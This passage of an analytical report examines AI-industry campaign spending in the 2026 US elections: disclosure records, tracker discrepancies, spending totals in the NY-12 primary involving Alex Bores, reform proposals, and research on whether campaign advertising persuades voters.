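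These reports don't include the ad or show which donor paid for it. The running total restarts every January, so Think Big's total in mid-February 2026 left out its December ad on the RAISE Act. That ad is included in the $118,353 that a separate FEC (2026) table gives for 2025.

Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions* points out that the FEC does not keep a database of the ads themselves. For television and radio, the best substitute is the political file that every station must post on a Federal Communications Commission website, usually within a day or so. The file contains contracts for airtime, including those for ads about national issues, with the buyer, price and schedule. Researchers can therefore find issue ads that are never reported to the FEC, sometimes before they air. The files don't contain the ads or cover social media.

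Google and Meta run public libraries of the political ads on their own services. Google's library lists each ad's buyer, the dates it ran, and a rough range for its cost and audience. Koltai used it to examine more than 300 video campaigns, then traced their funding through FEC filings. Koltai needed both sources to show that one network was paying for opposite messages about President Trump. Google and Meta also fund political committees, so they keep records of a debate in which they take part.

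Companies and lobbying firms file lobbying reports with Congress every quarter, listing the issues they worked on and an approximate dollar total. According to KERA News, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found more than 3,500 lobbyists who had reported working on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. These numbers exaggerate the effort devoted to AI safety bills, because a company doesn't have to divide its total by issue, and Public Citizen counts any lobbyist whose reports mention AI even once. The reports also leave out which members of Congress a lobbyist met and what the lobbyist told them.

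### State records

Spending on a race for state office is reported through that state's own disclosure system. The four states where AI groups have been most visible all require fast reports near an election, but their thresholds and deadlines differ.

| State | Where committees file | Fast reports of large donations and independent spending |
|---|---|---|
| New York | State Board of Elections | Donations over $1,000 and spending over $5,000: weekly, then within 24 hours in the last 30 days |
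| California | Secretary of State | $1,000 or more: within 24 hours in the last 90 days |
| Texas | Texas Ethics Commission | Larger amounts: by the next business day in the last nine days |
| Illinois | State Board of Elections | $1,000 or more: within five business days, or two close to an election |

New York requires independent groups to file copies of their ads, which the FEC does not require. It also requires lobbying reports every two months and publishes lobbyists' contracts. Reporters used these records to find the American Innovators Network's contracts for its campaign against the RAISE Act. California requires many political ads to name their largest donors, and non-profits that spend heavily on its elections may have to disclose some of their donors. In Texas, anyone tracing the spending relies mostly on reports due 30 days and eight days before an election, or on monthly reports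 from committees that choose to file them.

*A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (City & State, 2026), which covers both state and federal committees, shows how quickly New York's system can reveal donors. When the list was last updated, on June 20, a state committee formed on June 11 had already disclosed its only donor. Several new federal committees had disclosed no donors, though one of them had spent more than $400,000.

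The list also shows AI spending that the national trackers missed. Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's Democratic committee, supported Nathaniel Hezekiah for an open Assembly seat in Queens. City & State could not explain Meta's interest in the race and guessed that the company wanted to please Hezekiah's former boss, a senior congressman. The list shows no AI group spending for or against Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Senate. This makes it less likely that he faced a large attack before the primary, though the list may be incomplete.

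California's filings should likewise show which legislative candidates received help from California Leads, the super PAC that Meta and Google fund. National coverage has left this out because finding it means searching a separate system. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, says one person cannot reconcile fifty of these systems.

### What each total for the Bores race counts

Published spending totals for the primary in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) range from $21 million to more than $40 million. Most of the difference comes from which groups each total includes, but some seems to come from an error.

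Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two largest AI networks: about $8.2 million that Think Big spent opposing Bores and $13.1 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent supporting him. KERA News also used federal filings and counted only groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its total was more than $23 million.

The discrepancy appears to come from the records for Jobs and Democracy PAC. On December 1, Transformer still listed the committee's spending on Bores as $15.03 million, about $1.9 million more than the amount in Sledge's total. Adding Think Big's $8.16 million gives $23.2 million, which matches KERA's figure.

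The most likely cause is duplicate entries. Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* lists each of the committee's June purchases. A digital ad buy of $294,142 appears six times between June 15 and June 17, and one of $114,285 appears five times on June 16. Counting each amount once would remove $1.93 million, almost exactly the gap. The match could be a coincidence, since other amounts recur too and a committee may buy several equal blocks of advertising. The original filings give every purchase a transaction number, so comparing those numbers should settle the question. The lower figure is probably right, because by August Tech Influence Watch also reported $13 million for the committee.

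The $27 million total adds smaller groups that supported Bores. Rogelberg divides it into $19 million for him and $8 million against. The known parts match that total only if Jobs and Democracy PAC spent the higher amount:

- Think Big: $8.16 million
- Jobs and Democracy PAC: $15.03 million
- You Can Push Back: $3.5 million
- Guardrails Alliance: $0.285 million

These figures add up to $26.98 million. Using $13.1 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC lowers the total to about $25 million. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, an early count, lists about $0.6 million in spending by Dream NYC, another group supporting Bores. A careful total for all the AI money would therefore be closer to $26 million than $27 million, unless Dream NYC spent much more in the final weeks.

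A different figure of $26 million counts only spending on ads, but includes groups with no connection to AI. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* reported on primary day that outside groups had spent more than $40 million on the race. More than $26 million of that had gone on ads, according to AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising.

| Published total | Source | What it counts |
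|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Over $23 million | KERA News | Apparently the same two committees, with possible duplicates |
| Over $26 million | AdImpact, in Gizmodo | Ads only, including some by groups unrelated to AI |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | AI groups on both sides, with the same possible duplicates |
| Over $29 million | KERA News | "AI and tech groups", not itemized |
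| Over $40 million | Gizmodo | All outside groups |

The largest total can be explained by adding other groups' spending to the AI money. Michael Bloomberg's $10 million for Micah Lasher and the at least $3 million that Nuestro PAC spent against Lasher bring the sum to nearly $39 million, and many smaller groups were also active. One of the major donors to Nuestro PAC, which says it promotes Latino interests, had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. City & State suggested that the attacks on Lasher might be part of the fight over AI. If so, Nuestro PAC's spending would be the only known AI money used against him. The evidence is thin, because nothing shows that Schmidt's fund gave the money for this purpose.

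Some published totals cannot be reconstructed from the spending listed with them. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) attributed $27 million to super PACs in general, but the AI spending it listed came to about $19 million. The article may have combined a total for AI groups with an older breakdown.

### Pledged, raised, transferred and spent

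Nobody has to report money that has only been pledged, which may explain part of the gap between Leading the Future's announced totals and its filings. Even people who should be careful with announced figures repeat them. The Campaign Legal Center, which knows these filings well, has written that the network "raised over $125 million".

Public First also announces large sums. In July 2026 its non-profit, Public First Action, said it would put $15 million behind a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to Jenkins. By early November its Republican super PAC had received only $8.2 million for all its work. The non-profit may have paid for issue advertising directly, or it may not have spent the rest.

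Money raised is what a committee has received, but adding up the receipts of linked committees counts some of it twice. Tech Influence Watch's *Leading the Future* listed a combined total of $80.8 million for the network in December 2026, including $75.1 million for the parent committee, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. The same site listed $75.8 million in July, and Leading the Future disclosed no new donations in the third quarter.

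The FEC's table shows that Think Big received $5.5 million in 2025. Conway gave it $500,000 that October, so the other $5 million almost certainly came from Leading the Future, which had already counted that money in its own receipts. Excluding the transfer brings the total back to $75.8 million. Adding all of Think Big's receipts to its parent's would give $100 million, though outside donors gave the two committees less than $76 million.

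"Spent" can mean all the money a group has paid out or only what has gone into independent expenditures, which voters might see. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, according to Koltai, but $40 million of that went to its own two arms. By December the network had put $37.6 million into independent expenditures. The rest covers staff, consultants, other costs and money the arms had not yet used.

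### Comparing the trackers

Few people read the original filings, so most published numbers come from a handful of websites that select and label the same federal data differently. The narrowest is AI Money Watch, which the advocacy group Demand Progress announced in *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026).

| Tracker | Source of data | Scope | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Influence Watch | FEC filings, corrected by hand; Google's ad library | AI and crypto money in federal races | Run by a critic of both industries |
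| OpenSecrets | Mainly FEC filings and lobbying reports | All industries | Non-partisan; campaigns for neither side on AI |
| Transformer's *About This Tracker* | FEC filings, updated every six hours | AI groups and AI company employees in federal races | Run by a newsletter critical of Leading the Future |
| AI Money Watch | FEC filings | Leading the Future only | Run by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards |

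AI Money Watch is useful for finding the candidates Leading the Future has endorsed. But for the Bores race, it shows the $8 million spent against him and none of the larger sum spent supporting him. Demand Progress openly describes the site's purpose as exposing which candidates the super PAC "is buying".

The main risk in using Tech Influence Watch is mixing up industries. White launched the site with a headline figure of more than $400 million, which combined crypto and AI money. The site also attributes people's gifts to the employer they name, a rule that White sets out in *Colophon*. Her launch article therefore listed OpenAI as a $37.6 million donor, although the company says it has given nothing to candidates or super PACs. Much of that sum came from Greg and Anna Brockman. The rule is reasonable for measuring an industry's influence, but it doesn't show who decided to give.

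Transformer links each payment to the original filing, which makes its numbers the easiest to check. It sorts groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", labels that both networks would probably accept. It also matches individual donors to AI companies. In its early count for NY-12, Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 and OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, so staff at the two companies were less divided over him than the super PACs were. Transformer is meant to replace old filings automatically when a committee amends them, but probable duplicates for Jobs and Democracy PAC seem to remain.

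OpenSecrets is the best source for comparing AI with other industries. It counted $43.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races, according to KERA's July story, including $16.6 million by Public First's committees. Citation Needed, using White's data, reported more than $20 million for those committees at about the same time. The OpenSecrets figure may be lower because it was based on older filings or excluded duplicates.

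Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covers more, with 17 committees and data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as well as the FEC. In June it put the money raised at more than $237 million. In August, Jenkins used White's data to give a figure of $107 million for AI-focused PACs in federal races. The larger figure probably includes committees active in state elections, and perhaps money that had only been announced.

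The original filing is a better source for a claim about one payment than any of these sites, and White tells readers to check it. When two trackers agree on a network's total, as they do on Think Big's $8.2 million, that gives some reassurance, but they can still share an error because they start from the same data.

### What stays hidden

The largest gap is the identity of donors to non-profits. A 501(c)(4) reports to the IRS annually, so its 2026 finances may not become public until well into 2027, and the public version of the report doesn't name donors. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that such a group must leave a record when it buys campaign ads in a federal race or gives to a super PAC. Outsiders may not see its other spending for more than a year. This applies equally to the opposing groups Build American AI and Public First Action.

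Public records show only part of these groups' issue advertising. When the rule on broadcast ads close to an election applies, the non-profit must report the ads within 24 hours, but it has to name only donors who gave specifically for them, not those who gave for general purposes. An ad about a state bill that runs when no election is near might be recorded only in a station's political file.

Paid online promoters are even harder to find. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI had used outside firms to recruit "left-of-center" influencers, whose paid posts on TikTok and Instagram carried no disclosure. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) is hostile to the network but bases its account on WIRED's reporting. Ad libraries can miss such posts because the money goes to the person posting, not the platform. The accounts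 Politico found promoting Bores, which may be connected to Chris Larsen's super PAC, posed the same problem.

Even a super PAC's reports may not show where its money ends up. On May 5, the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses each of paying nearly all its money to a single company created shortly after the super PAC was. The two companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

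Both payments on the first page of Think Big's February report on Bores went to Lantern Production Consultants for "digital advertising". The address given for Lantern is a numbered box in Sparks, Nevada. Jobs and Democracy PAC's report at least named a consulting firm that outsiders could look up. Whether Think Big broke the law depends on whether its vendor was a real business. There is no known ruling on the complaint.

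The records can also name a donor without making its connection to a company clear. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Perplexity, which is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity, Perplex AI. The article also criticizes the other side, reporting that Dream NYC had close enough ties to Bores's campaign for a watchdog group to raise concerns about illegal coordination. Committees' signed statements that they acted independently do not rule out such coordination.

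If a private threat to spend against a legislator works, there is no payment to trace, so better tracking of money would not uncover it. The conversation might count as lobbying, but the lobbying report would give only the subject and perhaps the bill number.

### Reform proposals and the free-speech objection

In its September 2026 report on the AI industry, the Campaign Legal Center proposed stronger disclosure rules, stricter and better-enforced rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates and parties, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. The Center argues that a tiny group of very rich donors now drowns out everyone else, in violation of the First Amendment's purpose.

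Fuller disclosure is the most achievable reform, since eight of nine justices supported it in *Citizens United*. Arizona already goes further than federal law. A measure its voters passed in 2022 requires groups that spend heavily on state campaigns to trace large donations to their original source, even through several organizations. Opponents have challenged it in court. A federal law like Arizona's could show whose money Public First Action transfers to its super PACs. It would reveal less about Leading the Future, whose largest donors are already known.

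Stricter coordination rules would address cases like Dream NYC, if the accusation is true. They would not have affected Think Big's campaign against Bores, because a group that only attacks one candidate does not need to coordinate with anyone.

Limiting the spending itself would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs in 2024, partly to give the courts a reason to reconsider the issue. A federal judge blocked the limit in July 2025, and its supporters appealed. Campaigners in Montana have proposed getting around the Court's position by redefining the powers the state grants to corporations to exclude political spending. That change would not apply to individuals such as Brockman or Marc Andreessen, who have supplied much of the money in the fight over AI.

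The free-speech argument against spending limits is that reaching voters costs money, so a cap on what people may spend is also a cap on how much they can say. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the government may restrict some speakers to make others relatively louder. The politicians who wrote the limits would also be deciding how much criticism they could face, and incumbents are usually better known than their challengers. A cap would apply to both sides, so Public First could not have spent $13 million defending Bores.

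Some defenders of free speech also object to disclosure, because people may face harassment for supporting an unpopular cause. For this reason, the Supreme Court protected the Alabama membership lists of the civil rights group NAACP in 1958. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. The concern is serious for small donors and vulnerable groups, but much weaker for someone who gives millions of dollars to decide an election. A high reporting threshold could protect small donors and vulnerable groups while still disclosing donations of that size.

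Disclosure would help voters, but it might do little for a legislator who fears being targeted, since Leading the Future threatened Bores openly. Only spending limits would have directly reduced what the group could threaten to do, and they are the hardest of the three proposals to enact.

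## How to judge what the spending achieved in elections

After the November 2026 elections, a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. Fairshake had claimed 91% in 2024. Neither figure shows whether the money changed a result, because Fairshake can choose races that its candidate would win anyway.

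### Why a win rate says little

White sorted Fairshake's 2026 races by how close they were. The group won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. (This count covers 92 races, one fewer than Fairshake's own.) If the money had had no effect and a coin toss had decided each competitive race, Fairshake could have expected to win 83 of the 92, or 90%, compared with the 84 it won.

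Fairshake's record is much worse when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side, because it spread small sums across safe seats and put large sums into a few close races. Other crypto groups also favor likely winners. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 32 of them were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

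These comparisons depend on how one decides which races are close. White, in *Election results*, treats races rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive and those rated "likely" or "solid" as safer. Late ratings can hide an effect of money. If early spending scares off a strong opponent, the seat will look safe by the fall, and the spending will look unnecessary.

A low win rate doesn't prove that the spending failed, either. A group that entered only long-shot races could lose all of them and still have moved thousands of votes. Whether a group's win rate is high or low, judging its spending requires an estimate of what would have happened without the money.

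### Separating AI money from crypto money

Most of the $250 million that White reports for the midterms came from the crypto industry. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Results that combine crypto and AI spending can mislead. The morning after the election, White reported that the side with crypto and AI support had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by then. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But $64 million of that $74.7 million was crypto spending in a single race, Sherrod Brown's in Ohio, which shows almost nothing about AI groups.

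The same problem affects the best published count for the primaries. White's tracker covers primaries for 88 seats, and the PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%). Only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, which again suggests that the PACs spent small sums on favorites and larger sums on harder races. The tracker does not split this count between the two industries.

### The AI networks in the primaries

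Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge. The fight over Alex Bores, who lost, accounted for $21.3 million of that, or 42%.

Much of the other money went to candidates with built-in advantages. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that one incumbent, Bronx congressman Ritchie Torres, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-industry AI groups. Torres won easily in November in a solidly Democratic seat. Super PACs from the two industries had spent $2.8 million supporting him, nearly all of it in the primary, so any effect the money had was on that race.

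### The AI networks in November

Both networks spent much less in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left across its network. It ultimately spent about $10 million on those races, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

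The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, two super PACs in Leading the Future's network, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, in her primary runoff and the general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

The table lists AI spending in this and other close races that Sataua and White covered. It leaves out crypto money.

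| Race | AI spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future's network, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future's network, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
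| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future's network, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First's network, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First's network, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First's network, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
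| Nebraska Senate | Public First's network, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

In these races, Leading the Future's network spent about $6.2 million, about 4% of it on its only winner, Moskowitz. Public First's network spent about $2.7 million, a third of it on the winning side. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

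The candidates' parties explain these results better than the source of the money does. Every Democrat in the table won, regardless of which network supported or opposed them. The one Republican winner, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Democrats also won Senate seats in Ohio, Texas and Kansas that night. Rouhandeh found that pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so a bad year for Republicans was bound to hurt those groups' record.

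AI money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a nickname and an issue. On the day he lost, voters around the country rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a Republican senator lost in Kansas that year, so Graham could have lost even if AI groups had spent nothing.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That description leaves out its own losses with Singer and Marques, and in Florida its candidate lost to Leading the Future's. According to White, most of the crypto and AI industries' money in close races backed losing candidates, but their public statements gave little sign of this. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had a reason besides the results to say so, because OpenAI was trying to distance itself from a super PAC that its president had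 helped to fund.

### What research says about campaign advertising

The best evidence on persuasion comes from field experiments, in which a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers compare them with voters it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 such experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before election day. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put great effort into finding voters who might care.

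Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries, unlike in general elections, probably because all the candidates belong to the same party and voters can't use the party label to choose. However, most of their evidence concerns mail, phone calls and visits, and much less concerns television and online ads.

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers general elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president to state treasurer. It examines how a county's vote changed when the balance of advertising changed, and compares neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of ads. Advertising helped candidates at every level, mainly by persuading people rather than by getting supporters to vote. Its effects were much larger in lower-profile races than in presidential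 ones. The study measures the effect of a candidate's advertising advantage over the opponent, so equal advertising by both sides should roughly cancel out.

A single ad usually does very little to change voters' minds. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomized experiments with ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, watching an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Effects may also be brief. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas to randomize its early television ads, and found a large gain in support for Perry that had almost disappeared a week later.

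An open House primary seems close to the best setting for outside spending to work, because voters know little about most of the candidates, who all belong to the same party. But if effects fade as fast as they did in Texas, Think Big's ads from December and January should have changed few votes in June. The ads might still have mattered indirectly by discouraging donors or endorsers.

In a crowded field, the attacker also can't choose who benefits. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) reports an experiment in an Italian mayoral race with three main candidates, where attacks helped the candidate who was neither the attacker nor the target. A super PAC is not on the ballot, so voters who resent its ads can't punish it directly, but voters who turn against its target can switch to any of the other candidates. In Manhattan, many of them could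 have switched to Micah Lasher.

### Outside money and state legislatures

The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling ended bans on independent spending by corporations in roughly half the states and changed little in the others. Researchers could therefore study outside money on a larger scale by comparing the two groups before and after the ruling. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house race by about four percentage points on average, and by ten or more in several states. Harvey and Mattia (2022), using a similar comparison, found that legislatures in the affected states became more conservative.

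Republicans did very well in 2010, and if states with bans were already more likely to swing toward them, the estimates are too high. La Raja and Schaffner (2014) found that such bans made little difference in earlier decades to which party won or how often incumbents survived. Their data end before super PACs existed, which may explain why their results differ.

If the larger estimates are right, steady spending across many small races can change a legislature even when each ad has little effect. This is more relevant to Meta, which has concentrated on state races, than to Leading the Future. But the studies measure a shift between parties, and both parties include supporters of AI safety bills. Nobody has yet measured whether AI money changes the number of legislators who support these bills.

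### How many votes the attack on Bores had to move

Lasher received 41,940 of the 107,890 votes and Bores received 37,637, a margin of 4,303 votes, or four percentage points. The number of voters the attack had to turn away from Bores to decide the race depends on what those voters did instead. Each voter who switched from Bores to Lasher changed the margin by two votes, because Bores lost one and Lasher gained one.

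| What voters did because of the attacks | Votes needed to decide the race | Share of all votes cast | Share of the votes Bores would have had | Cost per vote at $8.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All switched to Lasher | 2,152 | 2.0% | 5.4% | About $3,800 |
| All chose another candidate or stayed home | 4,304 | 4.0% | 10.3% | About $1,900 |

The attack therefore had to dissuade between one in 19 and one in ten of the people who would otherwise have voted for Bores. An effect of that size would be very large in a general election but is possible in a primary, especially since Think Big spent about $75 for every person who voted. The research cannot settle the question because it gives no firm estimate of the effect of a campaign this size in a primary.

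This calculation assumes that everything else stayed the same, including the money for Bores, which came to about $17.5 million using the lower total for Jobs and Democracy PAC. If the attacks decided the race, each $1 million spent on them must have changed the margin by about 530 votes. If a dollar of support also helped Bores as much as a dollar of attacks hurt him, the supporting money improved his margin by about 9,300 votes. With no AI money on either side, he would then have lost by about 9,300 votes instead of 4,300.

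On that assumption, the AI money as a whole helped Bores, even if he would have won without the attacks. This holds unless a dollar of support had less effect than 46 cents of attacks. It may well have, because most of the supporting money arrived in the last two weeks, when some people had already voted and others were seeing the same ads repeatedly. Extra spending also usually achieves less as the total grows.

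The spending for Bores was also not independent of the spending against him, since the attack prompted Chris Larsen to spend. Bores would probably have had much less support without it, so an estimate of what Think Big's ads achieved can't assume that the rest of the campaign would have been the same without them. Lasher also had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, enough to make any estimate based on AI money alone unreliable.

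### Did the attack help Bores?

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that a backlash had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was right about the margin, but the starting point is harder to check because there seem to be no published polls from before the attack. The earliest public poll, from early February 2026, had Bores at 9% after Think Big had been running ads for two months. If that poll was right, the ads had not yet helped him much.

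Bores's level of support was uncertain in late February. Public First's poll had him leading with 20%, while polls for Leading the Future and for George Conway's campaign both had him at 11%. In Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, Brad Carson of Public First said that his rivals had spent nearly $2 million smearing Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary". The nine-point gap between the polls was equal to most of the gain attributed to a backlash against that spending.

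Some of that gap may come from which candidates each poll listed. Public First's poll listed four, while Leading the Future's included several who later dropped out. City & State (2026) also pointed out that the Conway poll gave people no information about the candidates, so it probably measured how well voters knew their names.

The full results of Public First's poll fit the backlash claim poorly. In Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), 56% of those who answered one question said that what they had recently seen or heard about Bores was mostly negative, and 9% said it was mostly positive. Bores and Lasher had the same favorable rating, 25%, but 19% viewed Bores unfavorably, compared with 9% for Lasher. The attacks seem to have reached voters and hurt Bores's image.

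Bores had 31% support among voters aged 45 or younger and 10% among those over 65, who also viewed him more negatively. The ads may have reached older voters more often, because older people watch more television. But Bores, a 35-year-old with a background in technology, might have appealed more to younger voters anyway.

Later polls are easier to interpret if one compares surveys by the same firm, because their methods differ less. Lasher is a rough comparison because he was also an Assembly member and faced no comparable attack from the AI industry.

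| Polling firm | Period | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQR | Late February to mid-May | 11% to 26% | 11% to 23% |
| Hart Research | Mid-March to early May | 19% to 21% | 14% to 20% |

Bores gained three points more than Lasher in one pair of polls and four points less in the other. Each poll had a margin of error of more than four points, so either difference could be sampling error. Lasher is also an imperfect comparison, because he had help from Bloomberg and may have picked up voters who turned against Bores.

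*AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen 2026) makes the best case for a backlash. Bores's campaign bought its first ads on May 11, when he was already among the leaders, so his own advertising cannot explain his rise. The campaign's spokeswoman said the attacks had made voters care about AI regulation, which her team had expected to have to do itself. In the campaign's private polls, people who had received negative information about Bores were more likely to vote for him.

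That last finding has a simpler explanation. People who follow politics closely see more attack ads and more favorable news coverage, and Think Big would have aimed its mail at likely primary voters. The campaign also had reason to share only polls that supported its account. And Bores had help long before May. Jobs and Democracy PAC put $450,000 into supporting him in February, when spending on attacks against him stood at $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

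A fair test of the attack ads would compare Bores's result with how he would have done in the same district without them. Think Big could have approximated this comparison by leaving randomly chosen apartment buildings off its mailing list, but nothing suggests that it did. Without such a comparison, it is impossible to say how many voters the ads gained or lost him.

There is much better evidence that the attack attracted money and news coverage. Larsen directly explained why he spent his money, and national outlets would not normally write long articles about a second-term Assembly member in a crowded House primary. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, told Nguyen that so much attention was "a gift" for someone who had been almost unknown. The money and coverage could have helped Bores even if every voter who saw a Think Big ad liked him a little less. Calvin may therefore be right that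 the attack helped Bores overall, but he may be wrong if he means that the ads themselves drove voters to Bores.

### What the groups may have wanted

Whether the spending worked also depends on its purpose, the simplest being to defeat a candidate. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but nobody can show that the group caused his defeat. His loss was already likely in March, when prediction markets gave Lasher a large lead and the two AI networks had spent only $2.55 million. Forecasters knew about the attack by then, so the markets don't show what his odds would have been without it, but Lasher's early lead makes it hard to credit the defeat to the millions spent later.

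Election results are more informative if the aim was to put someone with different views in the seat. Lasher's position on AI was close to Bores's, so the $8.1 million failed by that measure. Leading the Future might still have preferred a winner less focused on AI than Bores, and Lasher's votes in Congress from January 2027 will show whether the two would have differed much in practice.

Spending meant as a warning to other politicians could succeed without changing who won. Molly White told Michigan Public before the primary that one junior member was unlikely to have much influence over AI regulation, and that the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates". Kovacevich also thought the groups were partly signaling to other politicians. Vote counts cannot measure whether the warning worked, though both networks' poor results in November may have weakened it.

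Access is the most likely reason for spending on safe seats. A group that supports a sure winner may hope for meetings and a sympathetic hearing, neither of which depends on its money having changed the result. There is experimental evidence that ordinary donations increase access. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the request described the attendees as donors.

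Nobody has run a similar experiment with super PACs, which can't give money to candidates but can spend far more to support them. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether the AI groups got the access they may have paid for, because lobbying reports don't list who met whom. Votes on preemption in 2027 will be public but hard to interpret, because both networks looked for candidates who already agreed with them.
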